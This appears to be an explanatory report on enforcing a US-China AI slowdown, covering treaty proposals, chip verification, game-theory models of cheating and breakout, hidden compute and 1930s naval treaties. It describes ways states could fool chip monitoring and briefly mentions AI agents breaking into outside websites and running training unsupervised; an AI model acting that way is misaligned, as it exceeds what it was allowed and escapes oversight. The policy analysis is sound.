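# Enforcing an international AI slowdown when a rival state refuses, cheats or stalls

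## What would an AI slowdown ask of a rival state, and where do Washington and Beijing stand?

An international AI slowdown is an agreement between states to limit how fast the most capable AI systems may advance, and a pause sets that limit at zero. People who want such an agreement fear that AI systems will become too capable for their developers to control, or that new weapons and mass unemployment will arrive faster than governments can respond. The United States and China would have to be its main parties, because most of the leading developers work in those two countries. As of early December 2026, no slowdown agreement exists. Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but neither step limits what companies in either country may build.

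A country that slowed down alone would gain little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Both figures are rough estimates from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

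### Terms, and the ways an agreement can fail

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well, and inference means running the finished model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that the chips carry out. Verification means the inspections, records and technical measurements that each party uses to check that the others comply.

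An agreement can fail because a major power refuses to join, or because a state reneges, meaning it joins and later stops complying. A state can renege openly by announcing that it is leaving, or cheat in secret, for instance by running a covert project, which is AI development hidden from the inspectors. A state can also stall by neither accepting nor rejecting the terms, or by signing and then delaying carrying them out, while its programme continues.

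A government whose rival refuses to join or openly withdraws at least knows that the rival isn't taking part. If the rival cheats in secret, the government has to discover it first, and the evidence may be ambiguous. If the rival stalls, there is no obvious moment to respond.

### What signatories would have to accept

The MIRI draft is the strictest of the three main proposals. States would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The ban would cover runs of a size that Chinese and American companies have already completed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but the halt on going further might last decades.

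A limit on training size would not stop AI progress by itself, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement, and enforcement would range from sanctions to disrupting a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up the US technological lead and useful AI, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think racing is worse.

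*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026, would let development continue at a managed speed. It is a year-by-year story up to 2040, with supplements on the details. In the story the US government always chooses well, by assumption, while other countries behave as they plausibly would, which includes trying to get round the deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text and openly admires it, describes three steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, establish where all existing chips are, and then move those chips into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing.

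After that, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would keep training models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause for about a decade at systems roughly as able as the best human minds, and use those systems to work on making more powerful ones safe. A signatory to Plan A would keep most of the economic benefit of AI but give up the chance to win the race and nearly all secrecy about its data centres.

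Plan A also warns against going too slowly, which the MIRI draft treats as a much smaller danger. Arms-control treaties tend to decay, a longer slowdown gives hidden chips more time to produce something dangerous, and technical progress keeps reducing the hardware a cheat would need. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the agreement to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

The third proposal focuses more on inspection than on any particular limit. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary from August 2026, calls it whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's AI companies. They would have broad physical access, could question staff, and could read but not alter internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. According to the commentary, most AI companies already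 record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment, which means much of the apparatus is in place.

With that much access, governments could enforce more detailed rules than a cap on FLOP. The commentary's main target is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, compounding progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. Inspectors could start with the jobs using the most compute and check whether they are research into new capabilities. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision and stop AI systems from launching training runs on their own. They could also measure how much a model improves during post-training, the later stage in which developers sharpen particular skills, and block its release if it improves too much. Safety training and narrow work in fields such as medicine could continue.

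Of the three proposals, the MIRI draft requires a signatory to give up the most progress, whole-lab inspection requires it to give up the most privacy, and Plan A requires some of each. A government could consistently accept one of these and refuse another, so it is hard to say that a state is "refusing a slowdown" without specifying which terms it was offered.

### Counting chips and checking training runs

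All three proposals depend on knowing where the chips are. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few can manufacture them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Auditors would use those firms' production records to count the chips and their sales records to trace them to buyers. They would then subtract the chips in each country's declared data centres, and intelligence services would have to look for the rest.

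The parties to a slowdown could look for AI chips in several ways. A large data centre draws as much electricity as a power plant can supply and shows up on satellite images. Scher and colleagues also list tips from whistleblowers, mandatory reporting and challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a site it finds suspicious. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips, but this is a forecast, since nobody has carried out such a count.

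Checking a training run is partly a matter of multiplication. The compute that goes into a run is

C = N × s × u × t

where N is the number of chips, s the top speed of each chip, u the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and t the running time. The formula makes sense of another rule in the MIRI draft, which forbids anyone to gather more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) One H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed. If it achieves half of that, 16 chips manage 8 × 10^15 a second and need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A run at lower numerical precision might take two. An owner of a small, unwatched cluster would therefore struggle to break the upper limit. The same cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, though, so the chip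 rule does much less to protect the band in which runs need approval.

Inspectors also have to work out what the chips inside a declared data centre are doing. Under the MIRI draft, they would start with continuous physical access and try to distinguish training from inference. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would do some of this work, allowing more uses of the chips with fewer visits. Plan A relies on monitoring equipment that it estimates would take one or two years to get ready.

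Sceptics of a slowdown focus their criticism on this equipment. According to AI Frontiers, they argue that states will reject monitoring that leaks trade secrets, and that monitoring that protects those secrets is not yet robust. A determined government could physically extract the cryptographic keys from a chip, or use lasers to flip individual bits, to make a forbidden job look like a permitted one. The sceptics therefore think an agreement has to wait for years of research.

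The commentary proposes sending human inspectors, who could read the logs and talk to the engineers instead of relying on a sensor. It argues that inspectors would add little to the leakage of trade secrets, because spies and hackers can already steal most of what a frontier company knows. The proposal is stronger on faked readings than on trade secrets. Inspectors could deal with faked readings at any site they can enter, but they would not help with undeclared sites, for which the proposal falls back on counting chips. The argument about trade secrets is weaker because a government that believes its companies are ahead may tolerate some theft and still object to letting its rival's inspectors in. The commentary also offers no trial of the method, only the precedent of American and Russian inspectors counting nuclear warheads at each other's bases, and warheads are much easier to recognise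 than a forbidden line of research.

Some activity would remain hard to detect under any of these schemes. A new algorithm can exist in a researcher's head or a short file, which is why the MIRI draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to police research. Distinguishing training from inference also helps less than it seems to, because a data centre that only runs finished models can run thousands of AI agents doing AI research. For that reason, whole-lab inspectors would track how much compute a company uses for internal inference. A fixed compute limit also becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at 10^24 FLOP when an agreement takes effect to be more capable, perhaps far more, than models trained with that much compute today. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, an agreement that works without trust becomes impossible once university-grade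 hardware is enough to train a dangerous system.

### Washington: companies ask for brakes, the president declines

The call for an international effort has come largely from within the American industry. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the message. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown to start immediately.

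Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

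President Trump took the opposite position. In late September, around the time of his summit with Xi (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), he said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". His officials were meanwhile talking to China about AI risks, a contrast Roytburg drew at the time in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

### The dialogue and the incident channel

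In September, during trade talks in the United States, the two governments held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

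The U.S. and Chinese accounts of the talks match closely in substance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and says another exchange will take place "by November 2026". The Chinese version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says they will meet "in November 2026". Both describe the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions a limit on training, compute or the pace of development.

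The channel could still be useful. If AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents have broken into outside websites, a warning might stop the victim from mistaking the intrusion for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report from November, cites the investor Stephen Wu on two open questions, whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. In the same report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

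### What November changed

On 10 November Bessent set modest aims for the next stage. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

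Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so its report is a fair guide to the position Beijing wants on the record. That position does not require a government to slow its AI development.

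After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Bessent added that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

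The other was a change in language from Trump, who had firmly opposed regulation. On 20 November he told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no detail on what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the APEC summit that same week, Trump had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The two statements are compatible if the guardrails are a few bilateral rules on incidents and weapons, but hard to reconcile if they include foreign inspectors and a ceiling on capability.

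Both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day or, if they did, what they agreed. Shortly before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be more demanding than a hotline but still well short of a slowdown. The G20 group of large economies is due to hold its leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026).

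### Either power could refuse

The public record gives at least as much reason to expect a refusal from Washington as from Beijing, although American discussion of a slowdown usually assumes that China would be the one to refuse. The US is ahead, its president has rejected brakes on AI, and the MIRI researchers say their agreement would give up the American lead. The AI Futures Project thinks China might well accept Plan A, partly because an enforced tie benefits the side that is behind.

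China would have its own reasons to refuse. It would have to let American inspectors into its data centres and, under whole-lab inspection, let them read its companies' internal messages, while Washington continues to restrict its access to chips. Officials in Beijing could reasonably ask whether the inspectors were there to verify a limit or to find out what to restrict next. They might also doubt that the United States would keep to an agreement after the president who signed it left office, just as American officials doubt that China would declare every chip. Neither side has had to decide yet, because the statements of September and November contain no slowdown terms.

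## When does a state gain by refusing or cheating?

Game theorists would model the choice between slowing down and racing as a table of payoffs. Suppose two states each decide, every period, whether to restrain their AI programmes or race. Each gets 3 per period if both restrain, but only 1 if both race, since the race is costly and dangerous for both. If one races in secret while the other restrains, the state that races gets 4 and the state that restrains gets 0. The numbers are made up, and only their order and the gaps between them matter.

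| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| State A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If the states played this game only once, both would race. A state that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This prisoner's dilemma gives a government a reason to cheat on an agreement that it sincerely wants to exist. It doesn't explain why a government would refuse one, because refusal leads to the open race and a payoff of 1.

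### How soon must cheating come to light?

Repetition changes the result, because a state that cheats now can lose the agreement later. The symbol δ (delta) stands for how much a government values a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, it values the later payoff nine-tenths as much. A government has a low δ if it is impatient or doubts the agreement will last.

Suppose the victim discovers the cheating after k periods, and both states then race for good. A state that always complies collects 3 in every period, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A cheat collects 4 in each of the first k periods and 1 in every period after that, which adds up to (4 − 3δ^k)/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

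δ^k ≥ 1/3

A cheating state gains 1 per period until the victim finds out and loses 2 per period from then on. It does better by complying only if its discount factor, δ, is at least about 0.33 when discovery takes one period, 0.83 when it takes six, and 0.91 when it takes twelve. A government with a δ of 0.9 would therefore comply if it expected discovery after six periods, and cheat if it expected discovery after twelve.

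This test is surprisingly easy to pass. A government that discounts the future by 5% a year would comply even if its rival took twenty years to notice the cheating. No security official would accept inspections that slow. They suffice in the game because it implicitly assumes that the victim can always return to an even race, however late it discovers the cheating.

### When a breakout is decisive

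A breakout is a sudden or secret advance past the agreed limit, meant to gain a lead before others can respond. The response window is the time between the start of a breakout and the point at which no response can undo its advantage. If the victim takes longer than that to detect the breakout, the cheating state keeps its payoff of 4 forever and the victim stays at 0. Cheating is then worth 4/(1 − δ) and complying 3/(1 − δ), so cheating is the better choice at every value of δ. A more patient government is even more tempted to cheat, because it values a permanent lead more.

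What can still hold the cheat back is the chance that the rival finds out in time. Call that chance q. If the rival finds out in time, both race and the cheat gets 1; otherwise it gets 4. Leaving aside whatever the cheat gains before anyone notices, it does better to comply if

3 ≥ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4

which means that q must be at least one-third. The answer depends heavily on the prize. If a government thinks a decisive lead in AI is worth 10 instead of 4, q must be about 78%.

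Nobody knows how long the response window for AI would be. Nuclear inspectors can calculate how fast a state could enrich enough uranium for one bomb and time their visits accordingly. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that AI has no comparable science, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and researchers poorly understand the link between training compute and performance. A cautious government would have to plan for the shortest window it considers plausible, and so demand more inspection than its rival may think reasonable.

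### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

A government that expects to lose control of whatever it builds in a secret race would value cheating alone less than mutual restraint. Suppose it values cheating alone at 2, instead of the 4 used so far, and mutual restraint still at 3. It then prefers to restrain if its rival does (3 against 2) and to race if its rival does (1 against 0).

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to chase a hare. A state in a stag hunt doesn't want to exploit a rival that complies, and races only because it fears the rival will race. If it believes the rival will show restraint with probability p, then restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so it should show restraint whenever p is at least one-half.

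In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections help because they make it possible to punish cheating. In a stag hunt, they help by reassuring each state that its rival is complying, which may be enough even if the penalties are weak. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse call this problem of reassurance an "assurance dilemma". They cite an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might carry on. A state in a stag hunt would reason this way, but a state in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing in public, so such statements are weak evidence of which game a government thinks it is playing.

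The two governments could also see the situation differently. If Beijing feared losing control of AI and Washington mainly feared coming second, Beijing would need strong penalties to hold Washington to the agreement, while Washington would need only good evidence that Beijing was complying. If their fears were reversed, their needs would be too. Each government will probably plan for the worse case, since it can't know which outcome the other fears more.

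### Why a government might refuse a deal it would keep

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach, because a state that expects the terms to bind it for decades has more reason to hold out for good ones.

The payoff game can illustrate his point. Suppose the two states could sign either of two versions of the agreement. One gives the United States 3.5 per period and China 2.5, and the other reverses those payoffs. Until they settle, they race and get 1 each. Holding out for n periods and then winning the better version is worth more to a state than accepting the worse version now if δ^n is greater than 0.6. That makes it worth holding out for up to four periods with a δ of 0.9, and up to 25 with a δ of 0.98. The higher δ also makes the agreement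 much easier to enforce, since restraint would survive a detection delay of 54 periods instead of 10. The governments best able to keep a slowdown could therefore take the longest to sign one, while the AI systems they were bargaining over grew more capable.

Inspections can give a state a reason to refuse. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a state must reveal enough about its weapons to prove it is complying, but not so much that it endangers its own security. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions. Suppose inspections thorough enough to catch any cheating within one period also expose secrets worth 2.5 per period to each state. Restraint is then worth only 0.5, less than the 1 each would get from racing, so both states would refuse even though the inspections would catch any cheating.

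A state that discloses its AI data centres risks more than leaked trade secrets, because a rival could use the list to choose targets. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want to ease this conflict between verification and secrecy with chips that check the rules locally and report only whether their owner complied. Ammann helped write the proposal for such chips, so their assessment is not independent. They concede that the cryptographic proofs that would reveal the least still need too much computing power for most AI work.

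A state may also refuse because an agreement would erode its lead. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to Plan A, points out that under the plan the US share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. China also has access to the published algorithms. If the deal then broke down and a race began, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today. A US government that thought it would probably win a race now, and that the race would be fairly safe, would have good reason to turn the deal down. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that five forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which produced Plan A, put the chance of the plan happening at 3 to 15%, and of a near-maximum-speed race at 25 to 50%.

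### A model in which the response window shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combined a response window, the cost of monitoring and voluntary membership in one model. In the main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to pause capability research for three years while continuing safety research.

The follower normally advances in two ways: by its own research, and by diffusion, which means picking up knowledge that the leader has already developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast while the gap is wide and fades as the follower gets close. That is why a follower six months behind needs more than six months to catch a leader that has halted. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs is

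T = ln(1 + u) / g

where g is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. Gan set his model to produce a catch-up time of 12 months. For this to be true of a follower six months behind, about 81% of its progress at the start has to come from diffusion. Nobody has measured that share.

Under the pause, the two countries' AI systems don't improve, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes diminishing returns to compute, so research capacity doubles only once a year. The later a follower starts cheating, the more compute it has to close the same gap. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months if it starts immediately to 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 if it starts after two. Monitoring only the gap between the two countries' models would not reveal this change.

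Gan's payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma: 3.2 for a successful breakout, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for mutual racing and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. The earlier test for q gives (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. If discoveries arrive at random at a rate of m per month, the chance of at least one in w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w, so a shorter window requires more monitoring.

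Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Mutual restraint gives each country 1.5 more than racing does, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. That maximum equals the least monitoring that deters a breakout when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

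The date moves a long way when Gan changes the inputs:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do, and verify, the same safety research | 25.5 |
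| The leader would win 60% of control in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

With half-price monitoring, the limit of 31.8 months has less to do with cost. By then, less time remains in the three-year pause than a follower needs to catch up, so the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. Cheaper monitoring matters most between near equals. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause. That is too short for any agreement at the baseline monitoring cost, but halving the cost lowers the critical window to 3.45 months and makes an agreement possible.

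The equipment may be cheap. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of a new data centre. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and notes that his game leaves out the loss of security described by Coe and Vaynman. A government worried about leaks would weigh that loss as well as the equipment bill, so for that government the agreement would fail sooner.

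### How far to trust the dates

Almost every number in the model is an assumption. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them as judgments. Gan chose the rate of compute growth, the cost of monitoring and the chances of catastrophe. He builds the payoffs from the values he puts on survival and strategic control, and writes that no evidence guides those values. He also gives the follower a fixed 12-month window to answer a breakout by the leader. If that window shrinks as compute grows, the agreement could fail at month 12.4. The model also assumes that there are no false alarms and that every discovery is public. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates, because in every variation where the countries have any window, it is shorter after two years than at the start.

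Gan's main example also relies on the strong assumption that a breakout is decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for the full three years, the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it to coerce or attack before the leader recovered. If what matters is reaching the most advanced systems first, the follower in this example has no reason to cheat.

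Even when the agreement works as Gan intends, it leaves a lot of risk. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a government that calculates its expected payoff correctly, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start, and neither country would pay for that at Gan's baseline cost.

A threat to restart the race also has to be believable. In the main example, the leader gets a payoff of 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from waiting, so it would restart. Gan also tests the AI Futures Project's view that a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather let the follower get ahead than race, and the follower would know it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold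 only between months 6.1 and 10.4. When Gan assumes a much safer race, with a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but restraint is worth too little to justify monitoring, and the agreement fails almost immediately.

### How much compute could a state hide?

Whether a secret programme could win also depends on how many chips it has. The published estimates are all judgments, and the 1.5% and 0.5% figures that people quote for hidden compute probably measure different things.

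The 1.5% is the share left over if inspectors locate 98.5% of existing chips, as in Astral Codex Ten's summary. According to Hamamoto, Plan A's main text arrives at 0.5% instead. In its calculation, sales records fail to account for about 1% of compute, mostly because of smuggling and scrapped chips, and satellite images then reveal half of that in data centres. The AI Futures Project's separate study of covert projects also gives 0.5% as its median estimate of the share of world compute that a competent Chinese project could divert. The simplest way to reconcile the figures, inferred from how each source uses its number, is to treat 1.5% as a cautious limit on everything inspectors might fail to locate and 0.5% as a central estimate of what an organised project could use.

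The 1.5% figure is ambiguous because Astral Codex Ten applies it both to China's own chips and to all existing chips. If China holds 8% of the world's compute, 1.5% of its chips is only 0.12% of the world total, and a project with 0.5% of world compute would be about four times as large. The 0.5% figure is safer to use because it is clearly a share of world compute.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers defied the US government to bring the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute. It is also roughly the scale of one million chips, which is 0.5% of the 200 million or so H100-equivalents that the AI Futures Project expects the world to have by the start of 2029. This doesn't show that smugglers could hide that many chips from inspectors, since a smuggled chip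 may sit in an ordinary data centre that Beijing would declare. But it does suggest that sales records alone would miss a lot of chips.

According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with so few chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. In Gan's model, a small follower catches up in a year, even though its own research is worth only what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. The results differ mostly because Gan's follower only has to reach the level at which the leader stopped, and it can use the knowledge it copies without additional compute. If using copied methods takes a lot of chips, a small covert project would have much more trouble than Gan's follower, and inspectors would have years to find it.

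### Breakdown and the compute overhang

The AI Futures Project considers open failure more likely than a successful covert project. Its forecasters estimate about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, or roughly 7% a year if the risk is constant. One member of the team estimates around a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal or is on course to do so. These are personal estimates, and there is no track record of AI agreements to check them against.

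The danger of a breakdown would depend on what the parties have built by then. A compute overhang, or "dry tinder", is computing capacity that accumulates during a slowdown and would speed up AI progress if the limits ended. Plan A creates a large one on purpose. It favours making AI more capable through more chips rather than better algorithms, because inspectors can watch a data centre and a government can switch it off, but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

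Forethought calculated how large the overhang would be. In Plan A, compute grows about fivefold a year between 2030 and 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. It grows about 100-fold again by 2040, after one more year at that rate and six slower years. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Two tenfold increases would make an explosion in 2033 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and four would make one in 2040 about 600 times as fast. One that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

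The multiplication is correct, but the fivefold speed-up is another judgment, and the result depends heavily on it. Gan assumes a weaker link between compute and research capacity, with 100 times the compute giving 10 times the capacity. A year would then shrink to about five weeks by 2033, which is still very little time for two governments to detect a violation, agree on what happened and respond.

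The overhang could also turn a stag hunt into a race. In the stag hunt above, a state complied if it was at least 50% confident that its rival would too. If falling victim to a very fast breakout leaves it with −10 instead of 0, it should comply only if it is at least 92% confident, even though it still gains nothing by cheating on a rival that complies. Forethought warns of this temptation to move first, and adds that Plan A would require companies to publish new algorithms, including those the parties banned as too dangerous. A state that broke the deal could start using them at once.

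Forethought doesn't think the overhang is a decisive objection to the plan. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly end in disaster anyway, making it faster does little extra harm. The danger is greatest if, without the deal, a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion. To address this, Plan A proposes that each party be able to destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapses. Forethought doubts that governments would go through with it, and leans towards freezing the construction of chips and data centres instead, while letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, a freeze would keep the response window from shrinking, because only the growth of compute shortens it. But better software leaks to covert projects much more easily than hardware does. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but argues for starting with slow software progress, since governments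 that changed their minds could still build data centres later but would be very reluctant to demolish existing ones.

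## What happened when great powers broke or left arms agreements?

In the models above, an agreement depends on how long a breach stays hidden and how long the other side takes to respond. Nobody can measure either for AI yet, but we have figures from past arms control for battleships, nuclear tests, germ weapons and missiles. In some of the cases below a government cheated, and in others a government, such as Japan or the United States, left an agreement openly and lawfully.

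### Japan and the naval treaties, 1934–1938

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States and Britain to 500,000 tons each, Japan's to 300,000, and those of France and Italy to 175,000 each, according to Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*. Many Japanese admirals resented the ratio, and by the mid-1930s Japan was demanding parity. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would end the treaty, as Article 23 allowed. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratio and to ban or tightly limit "aggressive war vessels".

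The United States regretted the decision but did not call it a violation. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) accepted that any nation has the right not to renew a treaty. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders weren't especially worried because they expected to win any naval race.

Japan walked out of the talks on a successor treaty in January 1936. Two months later the United States, Britain and France signed the treaty without Japan. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), the text as printed by the New Zealand General Assembly, included a provision in case a rival stayed outside. The gun limit would rise automatically to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan didn't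 accept it, so the limit rose.

Article 25, known as the escalator clause, applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or bought a ship that exceeded the treaty's limits. A party that wanted to respond had to tell the others which limits it meant to exceed, by how much and why. The parties would then consult to keep the departures as small as possible. Three months after the first notice, each could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required, unless they had agreed otherwise. The rest of the treaty would stay in force.

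Japan laid the keel of the battleship *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020). This was legal because Japan had left one treaty and never joined the other. In January 1938, the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan was building two battleships of "considerably greater tonnage than 35,000 tons". The British, German and French attachés all guessed 45,000 tons, according to NavWeaps, a naval history site that draws on the historians John Prados and Samuel Morison.

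On 5 February the three governments asked Tokyo for assurances that the reports were false. According to Hansard (1938), the record of British parliamentary debates, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden said that without them the three would resume their "liberty of action". Japan declined. That left a legal problem, because the escalator clause required an actual oversized ship or an order for one. In a telegram of 8 March, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), Hull admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of either. France couldn't confirm the reports independently, according to State Department records of the talks.

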